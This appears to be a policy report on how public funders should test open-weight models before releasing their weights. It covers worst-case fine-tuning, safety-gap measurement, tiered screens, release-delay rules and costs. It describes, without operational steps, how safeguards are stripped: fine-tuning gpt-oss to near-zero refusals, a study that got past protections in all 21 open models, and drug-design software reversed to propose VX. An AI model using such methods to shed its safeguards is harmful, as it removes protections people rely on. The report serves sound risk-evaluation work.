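The trial is still useful for judging public models. Olmo 3.1 and the first Apertus are almost certainly weaker than the commercial models the participants used, so they would probably have helped less. If open weights trail closed ones by only a few months, people have been able to download equivalents of most of those commercial models since around the end of 2025. To measure marginal risk in 2026, a trial would have to give the control group the best open-weight model as well as the internet. Adding Apertus would probably not help participants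 further, but adding a model that leads its field might.

### Why the gap may not protect future models

Ai2's computing power grew in May 2026, when the cluster that NSF and NVIDIA fund through OMAI began operating on NVIDIA's B300 systems. Ai2 did not give the number of chips in its announcement and said the design favours efficient use and sharing over "raw scale". According to the Thomson report, 4.6 × 10^23 operations took about 88,000 chip-hours on B200s, which are from the same generation. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 80 days. At the lower utilisation also considered in the report, they would need almost six months.

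In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that it planned to train large models itself. Ai2 might still use the cluster mainly for many small experiments, and the recent departures of its leaders may have changed its plans. But OMAI's first major model could be much more capable than Olmo 3.1. Ai2 is also working on agents that use tools, and tool use was where Olmo 3.1 did worst.

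Small public models can also outperform frontier models at particular tasks. In Ai2's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 3 judged distances in a 3D scene correctly 76 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored under 60 percent, according to ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6*. Gemini did better on some of the other tests. Judging distances has little to do with weapons, but the result shows that a model with a low general score can still lead in the area its developers chose. If that area were virus design, the marginal-risk argument would no longer apply.

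#### Specialised science models

Models built for one scientific field can be hazardous without being large or good at conversation. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reversed the setting that steered its drug-design software away from toxic molecules. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The company made none of them, and designing a molecule is much easier than producing it, but chatbot rankings would not have identified the software as a risk.

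Evo 2, a model of DNA, is the best-documented open case in biology. The Arc Institute, a philanthropically funded nonprofit in California, released the model's weights, data and code in 2025 with partners including NVIDIA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 percent of the EU threshold.

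Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, then checked that the finished model handled such sequences poorly. That test covered the model as released. James Black and colleagues later fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, but was still only a little better than chance at spotting coronavirus mutations that evade immunity. Although the recovered ability was modest, the result came months after the release, when Arc could no longer withhold the weights. A funder could have required the same experiment before release.

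The marginal-risk argument is also weaker in fields with few models. A new chatbot is one of hundreds, many of them better, but a new genome model may have only a handful of comparable alternatives. Releasing the best genome model could add real risk even if its abilities seem narrow.

#### Data, code and checkpoints

Full openness gives outsiders more than a finished model. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model, and it publishes much of that work so that others don't have to repeat it. Researchers can also continue training an Olmicro checkpoint with a different recipe, as Ai2 suggests. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the starting points for a framework for building medical language models.

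Publishing the training data and full recipe would also help someone build a more dangerous model. This risk is harder to dismiss than the risk from the weights, because companies publish many stronger weights but few publish their data and full recipe. However, a recipe is useful mainly to people with large computing budgets, and a lone attacker would gain far more from downloading a stronger model such as Kimi. A state or a well-funded group could use the recipe, but it could also hire its own experts.

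Openness also helps people find problems. James Landay of Stanford HAI argues that outsiders can't properly test or challenge a model without its training data. An evaluator with the data can search it for hazardous documents, which is impossible with most stronger open-weight models. On balance, full release is a reason to check the training data before publication, but only a weak reason to require expensive tests of a model well behind the leaders.

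### Which projects should funders test?

The evidence does not support expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on Olmo 3.1, the Olmicro models or Apertus 1.5. A cheap comparison with a few stronger open-weight models of similar size would be enough. The same probably applies to OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, because stronger open-weight models of that size already exist.

Among current projects, OMAI's first major model is the strongest candidate for safety testing, particularly of its cyberattack skills. The EU's planned frontier model is also a strong candidate, because a model with more than 400 billion parameters could approach the capabilities of the best open-weight models even if its design keeps it under the compute threshold. If Apertus 2.0 needs a new cyber evaluation because it can use tools, the funder should ask how its results compare with those of the best open-weight models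 at the time.

Models that design or predict viruses, proteins or toxic chemicals need testing at any size. Their funders should require a worst-case fine-tuning test before release, because a downloader can fine-tune the model on dangerous sequences that were left out of its training data. Weather and satellite-image models, which Ai2 also builds, do not need this testing.

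## What should be tested before a model's weights are released?

Developers of an open-weight model should test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version a downloader could reasonably make from it. This is more work than testing a chatbot, and few developers have reported doing it. But most publicly funded models don't need the full set of tests. A cheap screen can identify the few that do, and the funder can specify in the grant which scores trigger further testing.

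### Why testing the finished chatbot is not enough

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. OpenAI's biology tests included Gryphon Free Response, a set of questions that call for long written answers. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy further to bring out its harmful abilities, and that this copy scored above the human experts. A funder who saw only the first score would have learned that the model refused the questions, but not whether it could answer them.

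Outsiders can make the same kind of change. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team led by the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and could get past the safety protections of every one. Some developers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training. These techniques are still immature, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and researchers have reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples.

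*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also notes that OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but has no way to recall the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

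A test result also applies only to the weights that the evaluators tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that one released model can lead to many modified copies that would have failed the original test and that nobody has to evaluate before use. Worst-case fine-tuning is meant to anticipate those copies.

Capability tests are useful even if anyone can strip out an open model's guardrails. If the model can't give useful help with dangerous tasks even after determined fine-tuning, removing its refusals does little harm. Tech Policy Press describes the common objection that removable guardrails make safety controls on open models pointless, which is a good argument against relying on refusals.

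Refusal scores are still worth reporting because most people will use the model as released. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models both with and without their safeguards, and its review of leading companies' disclosures found that the companies rarely did both. A funder should ask for both sets of results.

Companies that release open weights have mostly not adapted their testing to them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing testing practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four proportional evaluation approaches. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, one met all four and most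 met none.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. This finding is narrower than RAND's, and the two are not independent, because Stephen Casper co-wrote both works. Still, a funder that required worst-case fine-tuning tests would be asking for more than nearly all companies do, which is a good reason to require them only where a model might be dangerous.

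### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues first defined the attacker they were worried about as someone with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To approximate what the attacker could achieve, the researchers applied OpenAI's best internal training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

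They first removed the model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then improved the model in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and work through specialist material, including examples of faulty laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They left out a third field, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from a worrying level.

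The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3 with its refusals removed. OpenAI had previously judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models | Against o3 |
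|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that textbooks omit) | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that go wrong) | Clearly better | Worse |

Even after the extra training, the model fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results were slightly more worrying than OpenAI's own, in which o3 was usually ahead. The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

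Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, along with considerations such as threat models and available safeguards. OpenAI published both models under a permissive licence. An appendix to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it did not. Funders should copy that practice, because a list of rejected advice is more informative than a statement that experts were consulted.

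OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned. Worst-case versions of those models would probably have scored higher than the versions it tested, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. When deciding whether to release the weights, that is a safer error than understating the danger.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach because the models used for comparison keep changing, the standards are OpenAI's own, and no outside body oversaw the decision. The first problem affected the study itself, since SecureBio could not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because their developers released them after its analysis was complete. A public funder can more easily fix the lack of oversight by appointing someone other than the developer to review the evidence.

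### Measuring the safety gap

Testing one model for dangerous capabilities reveals little about how the problem changes with model size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by testing five sizes each of two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama-3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

The safety gap is the difference between a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with its safeguards and without them. To estimate these capabilities, the researchers multiply two numbers:

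effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

They measured accuracy in biology with the WMDP benchmark. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 open-ended questions: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. An AI grader judged whether the model complied with each one.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10 percent of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. If it complies with 95 percent after someone removes its safeguards, the score rises to 0.57, and the safety gap is 0.51. (These are made-up numbers.)

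Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened as models got larger, probably in large part because larger models know more. Once a model complies with nearly every request, its score is almost the same as its knowledge score, which tends to be higher for larger models. A test of the finished chatbot therefore becomes more misleading as models grow, which matters for funders moving from 70-billion-parameter models to the EU's planned 400-billion-parameter one.

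The formula is flawed because it gives 0.25 to a model that guesses every answer and complies with every request, and because it doesn't check whether the dangerous answers are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues describe it as a limited estimate. They would prefer to grade answers to realistic dangerous questions against answers from experts, but they know of no such test and think publishing one could be a serious security risk.

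Their toolkit includes a second scenario that should matter to funders of research models, in which a well-meaning user accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless material, then publishes the result. Universities and hospitals are likely to adapt models like Apertus in this way, so a developer could usefully report how often the model still refuses harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning.

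### A tiered test plan

Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. The natural way for a funder to do this is to start every model on cheap tests and require expensive ones only for models with high scores. The cut-off scores below are judgement calls, and a funder should expect to revise them after the first few models.

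| Stage | Which models | Tests | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every model | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, cyber tasks with tools | Developer |
| Worst-case test | Models that pass a set score on the screen | Worst-case fine-tuning and expert grading, only in the field concerned | Developer, with outside experts |
| Outside review | Models whose fine-tuned version passes a higher score | Private tests and a review of all the evidence | Independent evaluator |

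The screen should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since refusals hide what the model can do. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. A base model such as Prelude 9B needs little preparation because it doesn't refuse either.

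The developer can test knowledge with WMDP, reporting biology, chemistry and cybersecurity separately, and laboratory skill with a public test about mistakes in protocols, such as ProtocolQA. The UK's AI Security Institute has a good format for cyber tasks. It gives each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens per model.

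The developer should run the same tests on the best open-weight model of similar size. The knowledge and skill tests need different cut-offs for deciding whether to fine-tune the new model. Models of similar size tend to have similar knowledge scores, so a low cut-off would mean fine-tuning nearly all of them. A reasonable trigger is a knowledge score at least five points above the comparison model's in any field. Models differ more on the skill tests, so the trigger there can be 80 percent of the comparison model's score. It can be below 100 percent because fine-tuning may close the gap. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial gains on many biology tests after fine-tuning.

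If a model passes a cut-off, the developer fine-tunes it in that field and asks experts to grade its answers. The model goes to outside review if the fine-tuned version reaches 80 percent of the score of the best open-weight model of any size, or matches human experts on a test of practical skill. Size no longer matters at this stage because a serious attacker can rent the hardware to run the largest models.

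These rules give sensible results for models that have already been tested. Apertus 1.5 would probably need no testing beyond the screen, because its cyber results were weak and its WMDP score was slightly below that of Llama 3.3 70B. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, so it would go to outside review.

Models of viruses, proteins or toxic chemicals should skip the screen and go straight to worst-case fine-tuning.

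A government body could carry out the outside review. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates open-weight models, but not always in time to affect a release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. A grant condition could require the same kind of assessment before anyone can download the weights.

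Some advocates of more open releases also accept outside testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US companies receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security threats. In return, the companies would regularly release capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

At every stage, the funder needs a report that it can check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template. A developer following the standard states which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, how many times it ran each test, and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard covers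 chemical and biological tests, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A developer can meet it with a clear report on a weak test, so the grant must still name the tests.

#### An illustrative 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a publicly funded, general-purpose model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers have made it better at using software tools. Every number in this example is invented.

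| Screen (percent, refusals removed) | Imagined model | Best open-weight model of similar size | Cut-off | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 68 | 70 | 75 | None |
| Chemistry knowledge | 55 | 57 | 62 | None |
| Cyber knowledge | 53 | 54 | 59 | None |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 35 | 50 | 40 | None |
| Cyber tasks with tools | 36 | 42 | 33.6 | Worst-case test |

The model succeeded in 126 of 350 attempts at the cyber tasks, or 36 percent. This is above the cut-off of 33.6 percent (80 percent of 42 percent), so the developers need to fine-tune it for cyberattacks. They can skip the biology and chemistry fine-tuning, which saves much of the work.

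The 36 percent figure would have a margin of error of about five points either way if all the attempts were independent. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the true margin is wider, and the model could be below the cut-off. A funder should send borderline models to the worst-case test anyway, because paying for an unnecessary test is better than missing a danger that can't be undone after release.

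After fine-tuning, the imagined model succeeds in 48 percent of attempts, and the best similar-sized model reaches 47 percent with the same training. With 350 attempts each, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance, so the imagined model adds no measurable ability for someone with that hardware. The best open-weight model of any size scores 65 percent, which puts the cut-off for outside review at 52 percent, above the imagined model's score. Security professionals solved 85 percent of the same tasks. The developers publish the results and release the weights.

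Suppose fine-tuning had raised the score to 58 percent instead. The funder would call in an independent evaluator, who might use a longer exercise that the developers have never seen. AISI has one called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the fine-tuned model completed 14 steps on average and the best open-weight model completed 20, the evaluator could recommend release. If the fine-tuned model completed 26, the funder should hold the release, provided the evaluator had run the exercise enough times to rule out luck.

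### Where the tests fall short

#### Knowledge scores are a weak proxy

The most widely used test of hazardous knowledge measures only one step towards harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get round its refusals, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the more resistant models did not give less usable answers once they complied. Users reach all twelve models through a company's servers. Resistance matters much less for open weights because an attacker can remove it, so the main thing missing from a knowledge score is how usable the answers are.

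A knowledge test is also unreliable if the model was trained on its questions. Wallace and colleagues used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to fine-tune gpt-oss, so a high WMDP score from that model would have meant little. Any developer that follows their method has to keep the training and test questions separate. Fully open projects have an advantage because outsiders can search their training data for leaked test questions.

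#### Weak attempts make a model look safe

Evaluators can easily underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full capabilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. AISI acknowledged that its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it hadn't tuned the models for the tests. Casper and colleagues note that even standard fine-tuning attempts can vary in many ways, such as the number of training steps, and that developers don't yet have good shared methods for this kind of testing.

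A developer that wants to publish its model benefits if worst-case fine-tuning fails to make the model dangerous. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, whereas a university team with a fraction of that budget would probably reach a lower level of dangerous capability and could honestly report a safer result. The grant should therefore set a minimum number of computing hours and require the team to show how scores changed during training. If scores were still rising when training stopped, the team hasn't found the worst case.

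Extra effort to raise a model's test scores does not always work. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the biology scores. Later methods may do better, and nobody can update the pre-release tests once the model is public. A good result on those tests is therefore evidence only about the methods available at the time.

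#### Missing human baselines

A score of 48 percent on cyber tasks means little unless we know what a professional would score. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the simulated networks and most of the competition problems in their cyber tests, but they did not measure this. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers either to give a human baseline or to explain why one isn't feasible and offer another comparison. A publicly funded team could take the second option for the screen, where the main purpose is to compare models. At outside review, the funder should insist on human scores.

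Written tests can mislead even when they have a good baseline, since leading models gave novices no clear benefit in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. If a model matches experts on a written test, that result should therefore prompt an outside review rather than decide by itself whether the weights are released.

Jin and colleagues compared their AI judge with three experts and found that it ranked the models in roughly the same order but scored them about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than the experts did. An AI grader is therefore good enough to compare a public model with its rivals, but experts should grade any test that has an absolute pass mark.

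#### Test materials that an open project cannot publish

A dangerous capability test produces some materials that even a fully open project shouldn't release, most clearly the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues withheld the weights and published only a general description of their method. Dombrowski and colleagues released their dangerous questions without the answers, and Jin and colleagues put their most sensitive prompts and the models' responses under controlled access.

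McCaslin and colleagues suggest a workable compromise. The developer leaves hazardous details out of the public report but gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. The Apertus team already shares its safety report on request, so it would mainly need to name an outside reader. A funder that requires openness must also write an exception for these materials into the award, or its testing rule would conflict with its publication rule.

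### What result should delay a release

A funder should delay a release if an independent evaluator confirms that the fine-tuned model meets two conditions. First, it outperforms every available open-weight model by more than the margin of error on a practical task linked to severe harm. Second, it is good enough at that task to make a real difference to an attacker, because a model that outperforms the others but still fails most of the time adds little danger.

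Under this rule, OpenAI could still have released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was clearly ahead of other open-weight models on one of the four biology tests, but it couldn't match experts at debugging protocols. It also did worse on most of the tests than o3, which was itself below the "High" level. The case would have been close enough to justify an outside opinion.

If funders only compare each model with existing ones, the total risk can still grow in small steps. A funder can limit this by setting an absolute ceiling on risk. If a fine-tuned model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, the developer shouldn't decide alone to publish it, even if another open model is equally capable. The evaluator should report the result to the funder and the government body responsible for biological security, who should decide whether the model can be released.

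Missing evidence should also delay a release. If the screen calls for a worst-case test and the developer has tested only the version that refuses harmful requests, the weights should wait. They should also wait if the project replaces the tested model with a much stronger one. Small changes between a near-final checkpoint and the final model are acceptable, as in OpenAI's study, provided the developer reruns the screen.

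Poor results on refusal or toxicity tests should not by themselves delay an open-weight release, though the developer should disclose them and fix what it can. A high score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, should not delay a release either, unless further tests show that the model can use that knowledge. A funder that blocked models because of these results would stop many harmless releases and do little about the dangerous ones.

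Developers could continue the project during a delay by offering the model through their own servers while the evaluator finishes, or by retraining it without the hazardous material if that material caused the delay. They could also release a smaller version that passes the screen. In each case, the delay has to cover late checkpoints as well as the final weights.

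## What would testing cost, and who should pay?

Running existing tests on an open-weight model often costs no more than a few thousand dollars. Skilled staff, new test questions and trials with human participants cost far more. One percent of OMAI's budget would pay for a thorough evaluation of one major model, and one percent of OpenEuroLLM's would pay for a more limited evaluation, but neither amount would also cover a new set of expert-written tests. Funders should therefore add money to each award so that recipients can pay for routine testing, and should hire outside reviewers directly. Public bodies and philanthropies should pay for tests that every project can share.

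### What each part costs

#### Compute

Running Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, cost an estimated $1.57 on DeepSeek R1, $2.26 on a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, and $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in April 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The cost for a publicly funded model would be much closer to the lower figures, because open-weight models are cheap to run.

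Tests in which a model uses software tools to complete long tasks cost more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports median usage fees of about $800 for running one AI agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a common coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars on frontier models. One pass through a more demanding benchmark cost over $2,200 on the most expensive model.

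The cyber testing format used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 875 million tokens per model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives input prices from $0.10 per million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, 875 million input tokens would cost about $88 to $13,000. Output tokens cost four or five times as much, but they are usually a small share of the tokens an agent uses.

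The Hugging Face article describes an evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times would have raised the cost to about $320,000. Repeated runs are worth the money because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one of the article's examples, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight.

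Evaluators can cut the cost of question-and-answer tests 100-fold or more by using a small sample of the questions, which still ranks models in nearly the same order. They can cut the cost of agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A funder can therefore expect the cyber tasks, which are agent tests, to account for most of the screen's computing cost.

Fully open projects could also face a large bill for testing checkpoints. Pythia, a family of 16 open models, includes 154 published checkpoints of each, or 2,464 in total. Testing all of a model's checkpoints can cost more than training the model, so a grant condition should require testing only the final weights and late checkpoints.

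Worst-case fine-tuning seems to have no published price. The Hugging Face article assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used training chip. At that rate, 100,000 chip-hours would cost $250,000 and a million would cost $2.5 million. The $250,000 figure is well short of the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on gpt-oss.

#### Staff

Public evidence is weakest on staff costs. The UK government publishes the total value of AISI's testing contracts, but the notices don't give salaries or day rates. On the funding site Manifund, an engineer asked for $13,400 to run safety tests on 10 to 15 open models over three to four months, including $8,000 for GPUs and $2,000 for AI models to grade the answers. The total comes to roughly $900 to $1,300 per model, but the engineer has a full-time job and asked for no salary.

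A project can't plan on volunteers, so the budgets in this section include paid engineers. They assume an engineer costs $250,000 a year in the United States and €120,000 in Europe, including overheads. An error in these assumptions would change the totals more than an error in the price of running the benchmarks.

#### Specialist test sets

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes its contracts. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records a £950,000 contract with the consulting firm Deloitte in February 2025. Deloitte was to write questions or tasks on chemistry and biology, develop marking schemes, and supply experts to set human baselines and grade answers. The contract also covers support for human trials, so the price of the test set alone is somewhat lower.

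Hard cyber tests can need more unusual materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy the vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A research funder should leave this market to security agencies.

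Test sets also become less useful as models improve. Axios reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. This is less of a problem for public models that trail the leaders, because tests too easy for the best models can still measure weaker ones.

Some expert-written tests are already available. *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes a 322-question virology test that SecureBio built with support from the AI Safety Fund. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can use the test. The update doesn't give a price, but a grantee with access has much less reason to commission its own test.

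#### Human trials

In August 2025, DSIT signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. DSIT (2025) lists about 20 studies of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks, averaging 200 participants for about four hours each. The contract also covers 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants. An equal split would be £83,000 to £125,000 per study, though actual costs will vary. The contract pays for participants and a platform but not for researchers to design the studies.

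Laboratory trials need equipment and supervision as well. The only published price is £210,281, which DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) records for a short randomised trial run by Imperial College Projects. The trial compared people doing a biology task with help from internet search, a leading language model or a human expert.

The cost of the larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues does not appear to have been published. The Frontier Model Forum announced that it was funding a study of the same design with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. That study is very probably the same trial, but the announcement does not include the amount.

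#### Outside review

In October 2025, DSIT agreed to pay SaferAI £63,543 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). This is the closest published price for an outside review, though SaferAI was reviewing methods rather than a model. An expert who only read a developer's test results might charge a similar amount, while one who reran the tests would charge much more.

A long-term research partner is far more expensive. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), Rethink Priorities won a £5 million contract to support AISI's research and evaluations, twice DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million. Eighteen organisations bid for that contract, whereas SaferAI was the only bidder for the review, because DSIT judged that, for technical reasons, there was no competition. A funder may therefore find many firms willing to do general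 evaluation work but very few that can do a particular specialist job.

### What 1 percent would buy

Funders have no established standard to follow, so this section uses 1 percent, a round number, to work out what the money would buy. That is $1.52 million of OMAI's $152 million and €374,000 of OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million. The table uses round exchange rates of $1.30 and €1.15 to the pound.

| Item | OMAI | OpenEuroLLM |
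|---|---|---|
| Agent tests on the new model and three others, eight runs each | $26,000 | €23,000 |
| Worst-case fine-tuning (100,000 and 40,000 chip-hours) | $250,000 | €88,000 |
| Staff (three years and one year of one person's time) | $750,000 | €120,000 |
| One outside review | $83,000 | €73,000 |
| One online human study | $163,000 | None |
| Left over | $248,000 | €70,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,520,000** | **€374,000** |

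The OMAI budget would cover serious work on one major model and leave enough to repeat tests or extend the fine-tuning. It would fall just short of also covering a laboratory trial at the 2024 price of about $273,000. A test set at Deloitte's price would cost about $1.24 million, or 81 percent of the budget, leaving Ai2 little money to use it.

The OpenEuroLLM budget would cover the same main steps on a smaller scale. The €70,000 left over would not cover the cheapest online study, which costs about €96,000. A test set at Deloitte's price would cost nearly three times the whole budget, so the consortium would have to use existing tests.

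Both totals overstate the available cash. NVIDIA's contribution to OMAI is partly equipment, which can't be used for a biologist's salary. One percent of NSF's share alone is $750,000, the same as the staff line in the table, and one percent of its initial commitment is only $181,000. OMAI will also release several models over five years, so Ai2 could afford the full set of tests for only one of them.

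OpenEuroLLM's participants have a similar problem because the EU pays only part of the budget. One percent of the EU's €20.65 million contribution is about €206,500. The agent tests and one year of staff time would leave €63,500, which is not enough for the outside review.

However, most models won't need the full set. Prelude 9B would probably need only the screen, which might take €23,000 of computing and three months of one person's time, for a total of €53,000, or 0.14 percent of OpenEuroLLM's budget. Funders should treat 1 percent as a reserve and take back any money not needed for testing, or let the project spend it on research. If recipients had to spend a fixed percentage on testing, they would pay for tests of harmless models.

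### When is the burden justified?

In a February 2026 paper in *Science*, Mougán and colleagues discuss how far a regulator may go in requiring tests from the companies with the most advanced models. The paper followed workshops on the question held by the European Commission's AI Office. Several of them work there, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Applying their argument to grants is an inference, but a funder also has to decide how much testing is enough.

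They start from proportionality, a principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, relate to a specific route to harm and follow good measurement practice. Under this standard, a funder could not justify requiring a toxicity benchmark as evidence about weapons risk, even if the benchmark were cheap.

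A test is necessary if every less burdensome test is less informative. The burden includes the money, computing, time and people needed to develop and run the test, and any intrusion into the developer's business. A funder should not require a grantee to commission a new virology test if SecureBio's existing one is as informative for the same purpose.

Balance depends on whether the burden of testing clearly outweighs the benefit for a particular model and developer. Mougán and colleagues would weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, its plans for releasing the model, and how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". These factors can conflict for a public project. A university team's small size is a reason to require less testing, but its decision to publish the model's weights is a reason to require more. A consortium that knew about a testing duty and left it out of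 its budget could not complain much about the cost.

The cyber example compares three benchmarks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model to the relevant code, so it is cheap to run and easier than a real attack. A model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

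This supports testing in stages, but it does not settle how much a funder should spend. Mougán and colleagues acknowledge that weighing the information gained from testing against its burden is an open research problem and ultimately requires a value judgement. They also note that the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

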